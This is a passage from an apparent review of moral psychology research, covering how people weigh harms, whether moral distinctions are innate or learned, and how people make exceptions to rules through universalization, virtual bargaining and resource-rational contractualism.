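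This consistency is strong evidence that the judgments have structure. Feelings that changed from one version to the next, or compromises chosen by chance, would have produced many more contradictions. It is weaker evidence that the structure comes from fast, unconscious judgment. Guzmán and colleagues argue that conscious reasoning could not produce such consistency, because people would have to remember up to 435 comparisons between their earlier answers. But a simple policy needs no such memory. Someone who always decides to save half the soldiers and spare half the civilians will be consistent, apart from the effects of rounding, because that choice maximises c × s. Most participants did not follow this policy, since their answers changed with the number of civilians who had to die for each soldier saved, but some may have used other rules of thumb.

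The experiment also did not limit time or attention. Participants took about 15 minutes to make 42 judgments, or roughly 20 seconds each, which is too short for elaborate calculation but long enough to apply a simple policy deliberately. If people's compromises stayed consistent when the war dilemma was repeated with a time limit and a memory task, that would be strong evidence that fast moral judgments can weigh one value against another.

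## How people come to draw these distinctions

Parents often tell children not to hit each other, but they hardly ever explain that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Yet adults on average judge it to be worse. People may be born with a moral faculty that supplies such distinctions. Or the distinctions may come from how people think about causes and intentions in general, including outside moral judgment. Children might also infer them from which acts adults forbid.

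### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) proposed that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. They took the logic of their case from Chomsky, who argued that children end up knowing more grammar than they could have learned from the speech they hear. Mikhail argues in the same way about double effect, and the argument has four premises:

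1. Children come to judge harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect.
2. To learn this from experience alone, they would need evidence that favours it over simpler rules, such as "don't hurt people".
3. They do not get that evidence.
4. If children acquire something that their evidence does not support, innate knowledge of the subject must make up the difference.

It follows that children have some innate moral knowledge.

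Mikhail cites studies of preschoolers to support the claim about what children can do. Three- and four-year-olds use intent to distinguish two acts with the same result, and they distinguish theft and battery from breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to school. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) describes slower progress. In many circumstances preschoolers judge an act by its outcome and largely ignore the person's intent, and they give intent more weight as they grow from four to ten. In Jean Piaget's example from 1932, young children thought a boy who broke many cups by accident was naughtier than one who broke a single cup while sneaking some jam.

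Both findings could be correct, since a child may be able to use intentions without usually doing so. But if the change takes six years, children have plenty of time to learn from experience. The studies also concern a much easier distinction than the one in the argument. Telling a deliberate harm from an accident requires only knowing whether the person meant it, but in a trolley case, even someone who causes harm as a side effect knows it will happen. It isn't clear how many adults draw this harder distinction, given how few respondents in the web study judged the two looping-track cases differently.

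Critics of the premise about missing evidence usually object that adults openly teach morality. Parents seldom correct a small child's grammar, but they correct her behaviour all day and often tell her the rule. Sterelny accepts that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an evolved adaptation, but he argues that it develops reliably because adults organise the environment in which children learn. He thinks no persuasive version of the argument from missing evidence applies to morality.

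In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail answers a similar objection from the philosopher Chandra Sripada. He says Sripada assumes that children have to learn only a list of simple commands, such as "share your toys". Mikhail thinks even young children know something more like a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency, which nobody teaches them. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations that partly supports him. Young children rarely received explicit instruction about moral rules, and what they did receive was mostly "no!" or "don't!". Explicit teaching can therefore explain how children know that hitting is wrong, but not how they know when the rule doesn't apply. Still, adults could give them evidence of this by scolding some acts and letting others pass.

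Even if the evidence is too thin, something other than innate moral knowledge could make up the difference. In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz (2007) counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to that trait. Fleas in a flea circus, for example, seem to play catch because they instinctively push away a chemical that the trainer has put on the ball, so the game itself is not innate. Prinz thinks morality is a similar by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes. Universal moral rules would not refute him, because people with similar minds and similar problems often find similar solutions, such as clothing, weapons and marriage, which most cultures have.

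Prinz also doubts that there is a universal rule against harm. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. Prinz argues that "avoid harm" is an empty rule if each culture can add whatever exceptions it likes. This goes too far, since a rule with many exceptions still matters if people have to justify breaking it but not keeping it. But nativists still have to show that the innate part is specifically moral, and the fact that children have little evidence to learn from does not show that by itself.

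### Climbers and rocks

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, looked for the source of these distinctions outside morality. If people judge actions worse than omissions because they see actions as causing more, they should see actions as causing more even when nobody gets hurt.

To find out, Cushman and Young took the 18 matched pairs of stories from the 2006 study of justifications and rewrote them with almost nothing at stake. In one of the original pairs, Ed is rushing five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging out of his car. The cord will knock a climber off a cliff unless he slows down, but he keeps going. Jack is in the same hurry, but he passes a climber who is already about to fall and could save himself by grabbing the cord if Jack slowed down. In the rewritten pair, the two men are driving to the theatre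 and a rock takes the climber's place.

Twenty people rated the original stories and another 20 rated the rewritten ones. They used seven-point scales to rate how large a role the person played in causing the outcome, how much he intended it, and whether the act was forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The table shows how much more causal, more intended and less permissible they found actions than omissions, means than side effects, and contact than no contact.

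| | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original stories** | | | |
| More causal | 1.93 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| More intended | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Less permissible | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| **Rewritten stories** | | | |
| More causal | 1.99 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| More intended | 0.69 | 1.15 | −0.05 |
| Less permissible | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The researchers rewrote the stories so that participants would see no moral difference between them, and participants saw none. They still thought that actions caused the outcome much more than omissions did, and that people intended the outcome somewhat more when they acted. They also thought that people intended the means to their goals more than the side effects, but not that people caused the means more. Contact did not significantly affect ratings of causation or intention.

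Even the simple rule that causing harm intentionally is wrong could therefore produce both the action distinction and the means distinction. Cushman and Young compare this to the American Model Penal Code, which defines criminal homicide in one sentence but leaves lawyers to work out what counts as causing a death. Their account doesn't cover the contact distinction. They think contact may matter because harming someone by touch arouses more emotion.

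The rewritten stories show that people draw these distinctions outside morality, but not that their moral verdicts depend on them. Cushman and Young therefore ran a second experiment, with 500 people, in which they removed either the intention or the harm. In one story, a burglar is running from a policeman, and a barrel hits a bystander. In some versions the injury is the means of escape, because the policeman has to stop and help. In others it is a side effect of making the policeman dive out of the way. The burglar either knocks the barrel himself or fails to stop it falling. Sometimes he does not foresee the injury, and sometimes he expects it but it never happens. The table shows the differences in how wrong people rated his behaviour, again on a seven-point scale.

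| | Intended harm that happened | Accidental harm | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means worse than side effect | 0.31 | −0.39 | 0.67 |
| Action worse than omission | 0.17 | 0.32 | −0.29 |

As Cushman and Young predicted, using someone as a means stopped making the act worse once there was no intention, and acting rather than failing to act stopped making it worse once there was no harm. But someone with specific moral rules should show much the same pattern. An injury that the burglar doesn't foresee cannot be a means in his plan, and a rule that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions does not apply if nobody is harmed. The experiment therefore does little to distinguish between the two accounts, and neither predicts the negative numbers.

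A third experiment, which compared judgments of punishment and wrongness, is more helpful. People care more about what someone caused when they judge how much punishment he deserves than when they judge how wrongly he behaved. For example, most people would punish a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who hits a tree, but think that both behaved about equally badly. If actions seem worse than omissions because they seem more causal, the gap between the two should be larger for punishment. It was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness, and it was larger for punishment in all six pairs of stories. The means and contact distinctions showed no such change. Cushman and Young acknowledge that participants may simply have been following American law, which punishes harmful actions more often than harmful omissions.

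Cushman and Young also took their results as evidence against Waldmann and Dieterich's causal explanation of the means distinction, because participants did not see means as more causal than side effects in the rewritten stories. But Waldmann and Dieterich's theory is about whether a person acts on the threat or on the victim, and asking participants how large a role the person played in causing the outcome does not test that.

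### Moral judgments that change causes and intentions

The account assumes that people first work out who caused what and whether they meant to, and then reach a moral verdict. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a finding that seems to reverse this order. People read about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants as much profit as possible, and he starts the programme. 82% of these readers said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Another group read a version in which the programme would help the environment and he was equally indifferent, and only 23% of them said that he helped it intentionally.

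The chairman knows and wants the same things in both versions, apart from whether the side effect is good or bad. So people seem to decide whether he caused the side effect intentionally based on whether they think it is good or bad. That would also count against double effect as a description of ordinary thinking, because the harm to the environment is a side effect and most people still call it intentional.

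Moral considerations also affect judgments of cause, as in the case of the driver hurrying home to hide cocaine. In a study by Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later she has none left to write down an important message. People were much more willing to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

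Cushman and Young replaced the climbers with rocks because they knew of this difficulty. Their first table contains an example. Contact had no detectable effect on ratings of cause and intention when only a rock fell, but it raised both by more than half a point when a person was in danger. Participants probably thought harm by contact was worse, and so saw more causation and intention in it. Using rocks keeps this influence out of the evidence, though it remains part of ordinary moral judgment.

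How serious this is depends on when the influence occurs. The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks people make an ordinary causal judgment first and adjust it when they want to praise or blame someone, so causal analysis can still come before the moral verdict. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe think norms are involved from the start. To decide whether the professor caused the problem, people imagine what would have happened if things had gone differently, and they find it more relevant to imagine him following the rule than to imagine the assistant breaking with normal practice. If they are right, no purely non-moral causal judgment comes before the verdict.

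Even then, the process need not be circular. Readers could use the rule about pens to pick out a cause, then use that cause to decide how much to blame the professor. They would need to know the rule at the start, but not the verdict. Cushman and Young's account would still need to change, because norms would already affect one of the inputs to moral judgment.

In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery (2013) object to the strongest version of Knobe's view, which holds that moral considerations influence nearly all thinking about causes. Almost all the evidence for that version came from people who read a description and were then asked what caused what. People also learn causes by observing one case after another, and moral considerations might not influence this kind of learning.

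In two experiments, with 63 and 48 participants, the researchers showed people a series of cases and asked how strongly one thing caused another. In a neutral story, a doctor wanted to know whether contact with a plant caused a rash. In the other story, a man trying to destroy a cure for cancer put an unknown liquid on the plants. In some series the effect occurred 75% of the time when the possible cause was present and 25% when it was absent. In others the percentages were reversed, or were 50% in both conditions. Ratings on a scale from −100 to 100 followed these statistics closely. In the first experiment they averaged about 45 for a real cause, 8 for something irrelevant and −26 for something that prevented the effect. The man's bad intentions made no detectable difference to the ratings, even though participants rated his blame at 7.9 out of 9 on average.

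Other participants, who read only a summary (such as that most of the plants had died), gave higher causal ratings in the story about the wicked man, so the stories could produce the usual effect. The absence of an effect in the first two experiments is less conclusive. If the true effect were the size the researchers called small, which is medium by common standards, the second experiment would have had only about a two-thirds chance of detecting it.

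This reply also does not help much with trolley cases, because people learn about them from descriptions. Participants in most studies of moral judgment read a short story once, and Danks and colleagues found that moral considerations do affect causal ratings when people learn about a case this way. A bystander who had watched many trolleys stop or fail to stop might judge causes without that influence.

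### Inferring how far a rule extends

If people draw these distinctions using an innate faculty or the general psychology of cause and intention, children don't need to learn much about particular rules. The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives learning a larger role. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that children work out the limits of a rule the way they work out the meaning of a word.

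*Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) explains the idea with an experiment on three- and four-year-olds. Children who hear a new word for one Dalmatian think it means dogs in general, but children who hear it for three Dalmatians think it means Dalmatians. Both meanings fit both sets of examples, but if the word meant any dog, it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

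The size principle puts this into mathematical form. Suppose a rule h covers |h| kinds of case and each example is equally likely to be any of them. The probability of a particular series of n examples, if h is the real rule, is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that h covers all of the examples. A smaller rule spreads its probability over fewer cases and so gives each of them more.

A child trying to work out a rule about toys might consider a narrow rule, "don't break toys", and a broad one, "don't let toys get broken". The narrow rule covers two kinds of case: breaking her own toys and breaking someone else's. The broad rule also covers leaving a toy where someone will step on it and standing by while another child breaks one. She sees adults object three times, always because someone has broken a toy. If each kind of case a rule covers is equally likely to come up, the probability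 of these examples is (1/2)³, or 1/8, under the narrow rule and (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the broad one. The examples favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If she thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, she should now be 89% sure of the narrow one, even though nobody has told her that letting a toy get broken is all right.

The same reasoning could lead people to distinguish intended harm from side effects. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of a child who might make a classmate cry on purpose to create a diversion, or might set off a fire alarm, foreseeing that the classmate will cry. A rule against making people cry on purpose is narrower than a rule against doing anything one knows will make them cry. If adults object only to deliberate cases, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

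This directly answers the poverty argument by showing how children could reach a fine distinction from a few examples that don't state it. In his 2021 book *Rational rules*, Nichols also argues that children learn the rules mostly from what people tell them, rather than through reward and punishment as in the learning theory of action values. May reports that Nichols thinks only a sadistic parent would choose punishment over simply telling a child the rule. May thinks children need both kinds of learning. Parents say "don't lie" but rarely list the exceptions, and children may learn that white lies are acceptable by noticing that nobody punishes or feels hurt by them.

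The 8 to 1 result depends on the examples being a random sample of what the rule forbids. Parents may object mostly to a child breaking toys because they notice that and don't notice her failing to prevent a toy from being broken. A child who understood this would expect the three examples even if the broad rule were true, so they would give her no evidence about whether it was. The studies of rule learning therefore need to show how learners think adults choose their examples.

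### A test on an imaginary island

Partington and colleagues tested whether people follow the size principle when they work out whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. In a video, four members of one group wore a ribbon, and the narrator said each time that this was against the rule. Participants then judged whether members of the other group were also breaking the rule by wearing ribbons. If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority, but not for them all to come from a large majority.

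The table compares the answers with the size principle's predictions for a learner who starts with no preference between a rule for one group and a rule for everybody. The last column applies the same formula to one example instead of four.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Predicted from four examples | Predicted from one example |
|---|---|---|---|
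| 20% | 28% | under 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% | 33% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% | 44% |

The answers changed in the predicted direction, and a simple tendency to think that every group has its own rules cannot explain that change. But people generalised far more than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. If the answers reflect how likely each rule seemed, that cannot be the whole explanation, because to match the table people would have to favour the general rule beforehand by about 240 to 1 on the first island, 10 to 1 on the second and only 2 to 1 on the third. The answers are closer to what one would expect from a single example. Perhaps people treated the four offenders in the video as one demonstration, since the narrator had obviously chosen them.

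In a second study of 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds were also more likely to limit the rule to the offenders' group when that group was small. The five- and six-year-olds usually applied the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size, although group size had some effect on how they put the rule in their own words. The younger children's broad use of the rule still fits poorly with a theory of how young children acquire narrow rules, but the experiment tested whom a rule covers, not whether it covers omissions or side effects.

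### Expectations about new rules

Nichols and colleagues found in 2016 that people needed only one example of someone deliberately causing an outcome to conclude that a rule forbade causing it but not allowing it. The size principle alone does not explain such confidence, because in the toy example one broken toy would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. People must already expect rules to be about what someone does, and a nativist could say that this expectation is innate.

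Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people learn this bias by forming an overhypothesis, a belief about what a whole class of things tends to be like, based on several members and applied to new ones. Someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found a single colour in each will guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one. In the same way, a child who has met many rules against doing things, and few against allowing things to happen, might expect the next rule to be against doing something.

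They tested this by changing which rules people saw beforehand. In the first study, participants learned either three rules that forbade producing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it. Those who had learned the broader rules were more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing its outcome too. In the second study, learning three of the broader rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third study, participants who saw examples of laws that people can break by accident were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

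These studies show that experience can change what people expect of a new rule within a single session. They do not show that the original expectation came from experience, since an innate expectation could change too. Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might have acquired it this way. A next step would be to find out whether very young children lack the expectation and whether it grows with the number of rules they have met.

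May finds the theory a valuable alternative to nativism but doubts that it covers enough. Many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, so children must learn many broad rules as well as narrow ones. Nichols can explain how children learn the broad rules if they see adults object to these omissions and side effects. But the theory then predicts that children will distinguish doing from allowing only where adults' objections follow that distinction, and researchers would have to count those objections to know what it predicts.

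May also points out that, in this theory, children learn mostly from what their parents or society treat as a violation, which makes it hard to explain how people come to reject the rules they grew up with. American attitudes to gay people changed quickly across age groups and religious denominations, and May thinks a major reason was that people discovered friends and relatives they already loved were gay. They resolved the conflict by accepting gay people in general. That looks more like noticing an inconsistency in one's own views than estimating a rule's scope from examples.

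A nativist can add that the size principle explains only how a child chooses between rules she has already thought of. To think of them, she must understand what it is to do, allow, intend or foresee something, and Nichols's theory does not explain how she acquires those concepts. She might get them from the general understanding of causes and intentions that Cushman and Young describe, in which case the two accounts would support each other. But explaining everything that Mikhail thinks children know, such as when self-defence justifies hitting someone, is a much larger task, and no experiment has yet shown children learning a principle that complex from examples.

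The accounts make different predictions about children whose parents regularly scold them for standing by while others do harm. If children learn the moral distinction from the rules they meet, these children should judge harmful actions and harmful omissions more alike than other children do, but they should still say that Ed, more than Jack, caused the rock to fall. If the moral distinction comes straight from causal judgment, it should be about as strong in these children as in other children.

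## When people make exceptions to moral rules

Children who learn a rule also have to learn when to set it aside. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose employees must hand in a progress report by five o'clock every Friday. An employee who spent the day helping her supervisor through a crisis seems to have a good excuse for being late, and so does one whose wife has gone into labour, but not one whose supervisor has already complained about slow work. The rule doesn't mention these exceptions, yet most readers will find it easy to tell which employees have a good excuse.

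The exceptions people make to moral rules are evidence only against the view that they treat those rules as absolute. A person can think an act breaks a rule but is still right because something else matters more. The rule may also be a shortcut for applying a more basic principle, which people apply directly when the shortcut gives a bad answer. Or people may have no rule and judge each case separately, often reaching the same answer.

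### Rules against harm and the number of lives

Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon asked people about a version of Footbridge in which a virus will kill billions unless someone pushes the man. In their study, 68% said pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24% said it would be wrong all things considered. Many people evidently thought the rule applied but should be overridden. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) describes this result and covers less extreme cases.

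In one study, 71 students considered 14 dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding with it in a cellar. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average willingness to cause the harm was 0.45 when six lives were at stake and 0.54 when 20 were. It fell to 0.37 when the story described the harm vividly, for example with the baby struggling to breathe. Students who agreed more strongly with principles such as "Risks to another should never be tolerated" were less willing to cause harm, with a correlation of −0.32.

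Bartels then looked at rules that people call absolute. He asked 48 students whether, for example, causing the extinction of fish species was acceptable if the benefits were large enough, or unacceptable however large they were. Anyone who chose the second answer had what psychologists call a protected value. The students also read about officials choosing between two harms. In one story, 20 species of fish will die unless an official opens a dam, but opening it will kill 16 other species. The table shows average approval of the officials' decisions, on a scale from 1 to 8, when students saw one decision at a time.

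| Official's decision | Student had a protected value | Student had none |
|---|---|---|
| Cause the smaller harm | 4.30 | 5.39 |
| Let the larger harm happen | 4.07 | 4.17 |

About two months later, 32 of the students rated both decisions side by side. They now clearly preferred causing the smaller harm, whether or not they had a protected value. They even rated letting the larger harm happen slightly lower when they had called the thing at stake protected (3.55) than when they had not (3.96).

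A student who says that no benefit could justify killing off species, but prefers losing 16 to losing 20, may not be contradicting herself. The question gave money as its example of a benefit, so she may have meant only that nobody should trade species for money. Her rule may come from caring about the fish, in which case letting more of them die would defeat its purpose. Students with a protected value still approved of the harmful action about a point less when they saw that action by itself.

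### The wording of a rule and its purpose

People also make exceptions to the wording of a rule. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments in which 2,473 people judged whether someone had broken a written rule. This is a different question from whether breaking it was right.

In the first experiment, 127 law students read about rules such as one that allowed only trained personnel into the control room of a nuclear power plant. Some students read that the rule was meant to prevent accidents. In their version, a research assistant who had done the training but forgotten it entered the room, which obeyed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. Others read that the rule was meant to hide inhumane research on radiation, and that a human rights activist defeated this purpose by doing the training and going in.

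The wording had the largest effect on the students' answers. But defeating a good purpose also raised their agreement that the person had broken the rule, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Defeating a bad purpose raised it by only 0.35 points, which was not significant. If the students had only been working out what the rule's author wanted, both purposes should have affected their answers. Their disapproval of the person statistically accounted for the difference, but they rated their disapproval after judging whether he had broken the rule, so the judgment could have influenced the disapproval.

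Later experiments varied the person's character, what he knew, and whether he was to blame for something the rule did not cover. These moral considerations also made people's verdicts depart from the literal text, more so when people had to answer quickly than when they had to wait. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people applied rules automatically and found exceptions only on reflection. At least for written rules, people seem to sense immediately whether someone has behaved badly but need time to attend to the exact words.

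### What if everyone felt free to do this?

Some acts seem wrong even though they harm nobody. Suppose a new fishing hook lets people catch far more fish. If one person at a lake uses it, the fish survive and nobody else loses anything, but if many do, the fish die out. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) call this a threshold problem in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. They propose that people solve it by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which they call universalization.

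"Felt free to" is important. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but it is not wrong to be a dentist. Everyone is already free to become one, and most people don't want to. The model therefore depends on how many people would act if they thought it permissible:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp[τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β])

Here n is the number of people who would like to do it, U(n) is how well things would go for everyone if they all did, and U(0) is how well things would go if nobody did. The number τ sets how strongly the difference between U(n) and U(0) affects the verdict, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference.

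Suppose the lake can sustain seven people using the hook. Let U be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out, ignoring the value of the larger catches, and let τ be 3 and β be −1. If three people would like to use the hook, the chance that someone calls using it acceptable is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If ten would, the chance is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, even if only one of the ten will use it. Someone who considered only actual consequences would give the same answer in both cases, because one hook does no damage in either.

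In the main experiment, about 600 people judged whether John may use the hook, knowing that none of the other 19 people who fish there will. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76% said he may. When they all wanted it but had refrained to protect the fish, 44% said he may. A further experiment makes it less likely that this difference arose because people think it unfair of John to take what the others have given up. In that experiment, the others refused the hook because they were attached to traditional fishing, and they did not know that it could destroy the fish. When too many hooks would wipe out the fish, 51% of participants found it acceptable for John to use one, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would.

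People also considered everyone's interests, not only John's. In another version, John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would kill the fish if everyone used it. Losing the fish would not hurt his business, but approval of his using the oil still fell from 71% to 42% when the people who fish there wanted to use it too.

Many people do not universalize, however. When 350 people judged the use of the hook with six different numbers of people interested in using it, 55% always accepted it and 18% always rejected it. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number became large enough to endanger the fish. Children aged four to eleven showed a weak version of the pattern in a story about taking rocks from a path. Of the 180 who heard both versions of the story, 26 approved only when no other child wanted a rock, 11 did the opposite, and the rest gave the same answer both times.

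These experiments concern acts that no rule yet covers, but asking the same question can also test an exception to a rule. The company would manage if every employee whose wife was in labour handed in the Friday report late, but the reports would be useless if every employee who felt tired did so. The difficulty is deciding how to describe the exception. "Everyone named John may use the hook" would also do no harm, and Levine and colleagues leave open how people rule out such descriptions.

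### What would the neighbour agree to?

People can also decide whether to make an exception through virtual bargaining, in which they imagine the people affected negotiating and make the exception if those people would agree to it. The 2024 study tested this with an unusual story so that participants could not rely on familiar cases. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to the property of Hank's neighbour, such as painting the house blue, and Hank has to decide on the spot.

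Each of 360 participants judged whether Hank could permissibly damage someone else's property in ten different ways. Most read that a stranger offered him between $100 and $1 million to do it, while the others read that the stranger threatened to kill his son. A separate group estimated how much compensation an owner would want for each kind of damage. Participants judged accepting the money more permissible when the offer was larger and when the owner was expected to want less. Yet nearly 60% of participants rejected every case they saw, as if the rule against damaging other people's property had no exceptions.

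A person who only added up gains and losses would also approve of large offers for small damage. Levine and colleagues therefore asked what Hank should do with the money. Many participants thought he should give the neighbour half, and others suggested giving roughly what the damage was worth. In a second experiment, with 163 people, the stranger pays Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, whom he has never met. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house someone painted by accident. The most popular answers were that Hank should accept the offer and pay only Steve (42.3%) or that he should refuse it (41.7%). Nobody chose to pay only Carol, and 1.8% chose to give the money to charity, although that would probably do the most good.

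The researchers ran a third experiment twice, with 727 people in total. Participants were clearly more likely to favour painting the house and sharing the money if the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree than if he was unreasonable and would probably refuse.

These results are good evidence that people care about consent and compensation, but weaker evidence that they imagine a negotiation. Someone could reach the same verdicts by following two simple rules, to respect what an owner would want and to pay for any damage caused, and by habitually splitting windfalls equally. A better test would vary the neighbour's bargaining power. If the stranger would be just as happy with any house in the street, each neighbour has less bargaining power and would get a smaller payment in a real negotiation. People who imagine a negotiation should therefore lower the payment, while people who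 follow the simple rules should not.

### Cheaper and costlier ways to reach agreement

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, treat following rules, weighing outcomes and imagining agreements as ways of approximating a single ideal. Contractualism is the view that what is right depends on what people would agree to, so ideally everyone affected would negotiate each case. Since this takes too much time and effort, people use approximations. A good approximation saves enough effort to justify the loss of accuracy.

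The theory's simplest model of what people would agree to is the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. The parties choose the arrangement that maximises the product of their gains, compared with having no deal. Suppose Ana and Ben divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ana and $2 to Ben. Giving Ben all ten produces the largest total, $20, but Ana gains nothing and would refuse. If they take five each, Ana gains $5 and Ben gains $10, and the product, 50, is the highest possible.

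People can save effort by imagining a negotiation or reusing an earlier result, and by settling many cases at once. The table combines these shortcuts. Methods nearer the bottom right generally take less effort and are less accurate.

| What the agreement covers | Negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | The people affected meet and talk | Virtual bargaining | Follow a precedent |
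| How much each person's welfare counts | A health body negotiates how to share out scarce resources | Work out how much an act would seem to value someone's welfare | Add up outcomes using weights already settled |
| A rule for many cases | A legislature debates a law | Universalization | Follow an existing rule |

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, write the choice of method as a formula, in a version of the theory meant for artificial systems. One should choose the method m that maximises

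E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)]

where each Δu is what one of the N people affected gains from the arrangement that the method leads to, C(m) is the cost of using the method, and E stands for the expected value. Suppose that following a rule yields a product of 40 at a cost of 1, imagining a negotiation yields 48 at a cost of 5, and holding one yields 50 at a cost of 20. Imagining it is best, with 43 against 39 and 30. If all the products were a tenth as large, following the rule would be best, with 3 against −0.2 and −15. People should therefore follow rules when little is at stake, and reconsider them when a mistake would be expensive.

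This explains why people have rules and why they break them, but it is unclear how they would know when to do which. To find out that a rule gives the wrong answer, a person would have to work out the right one, and then the rule has saved her no effort. In the 2024 paper, Levine and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that unusual situations may prompt people to think again. They also note that people may imagine whatever bargain suits them, for example by supposing that a neighbour would be glad to have bleach on his lawn because he never liked the lawn.

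The theory also has limits that its authors accept. It does not explain why people condemn acts with no victim, such as what Julie and Mark did, or why many people object when a worker with no alternative accepts terrible pay. Both sides gain from that deal, and Nash's solution gives less to the side in the weaker position.

Several published commentaries find further gaps in the theory. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that it cannot easily explain judgments about animals and people not yet born, and that theories based on rules or outcomes explain more than Levine and colleagues acknowledge. Animals seem an especially hard case. People could agree among themselves not to torture dogs, but most would say that torturing a dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog.

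Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, think the model starts too late, because a contract is of little use until people have found someone reliable to make it with. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Contractualist moral cognition needs a legalese-of-thought*, point out that the theory needs to explain how the mind represents a contract, and suggest something like a computer program that can handle probabilities. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) questions whether mental capacity alone determines which method people use. Levine, Chater and colleagues reply in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, where they welcome the commentaries for clarifying the theory's limitations and use them to revise it.

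The theory also allows for so many methods that it could fit almost any result. For example, people who always refused the stranger's money can be described as following a rule, and those who accepted large offers as bargaining. To make a firm prediction, researchers would have to measure the stakes and the effort each method takes before seeing the verdicts. Even a correct prediction would not show that agreement is the ideal. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also treats ethical theories as strategies for minds with limited resources, but it measures their success by long-run welfare. The best evidence for agreement over welfare is that hardly anyone wanted Hank to give the million dollars to charity.

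### Whether any set of principles is enough

Particularists, of whom the philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best known, doubt that there is a deeper principle to find. They hold that no finite set of principles captures good moral judgment, because a consideration that favours an act in one case can count against it in another. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, for example, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. This claim is about good judgment, so it could be true even if people follow crude rules and judge badly. The corresponding claim in psychology is that people respond to each case as a whole, and that rules only summarise their past verdicts.

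In the Friday report example, asking whether the supervisor would agree separates good excuses for lateness from bad ones quite well. An endless list of exceptions can therefore follow from one short principle, even though the fact that nobody could list every good excuse seems to support particularism. Similarly, in the fishing experiments, eight people wanting the hook is a reason against using it at a lake that can sustain only four users, but not at one that can sustain ten. Levine and colleagues modelled verdicts about both lakes with the same values of τ and β, so a consideration can matter in one place and not in another while its influence still follows a formula.

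A particularist can reply that the same problem arises again in applying the principle. To know what the supervisor would agree to, one must understand her, the employee and the work, and perhaps no principle captures that understanding. This is a strong reply, because participants in the experiments had little of this to work out for themselves. The stories specified how many hooks the lake could withstand and whether the neighbour was reasonable.

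*Rules*, a chapter on the case against rule-based accounts of moral judgment, concludes that the evidence does not justify abandoning rules. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from cases that researchers designed to vary one or two features. To test particularism, researchers would need the same people to judge a large, varied set of everyday cases twice, some weeks apart. They could look for principles that fit half of the cases and use them to predict verdicts on the rest. If a few principles predicted a person's verdicts about as well as her own earlier answers did, particularism would have little left to explain. If every new batch of cases required new principles, and people still agreed with one another about those cases, particularism would look much more plausible. The agreement matters because no set of principles would predict careless or random answers either.

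## Effects of order, wording and culture

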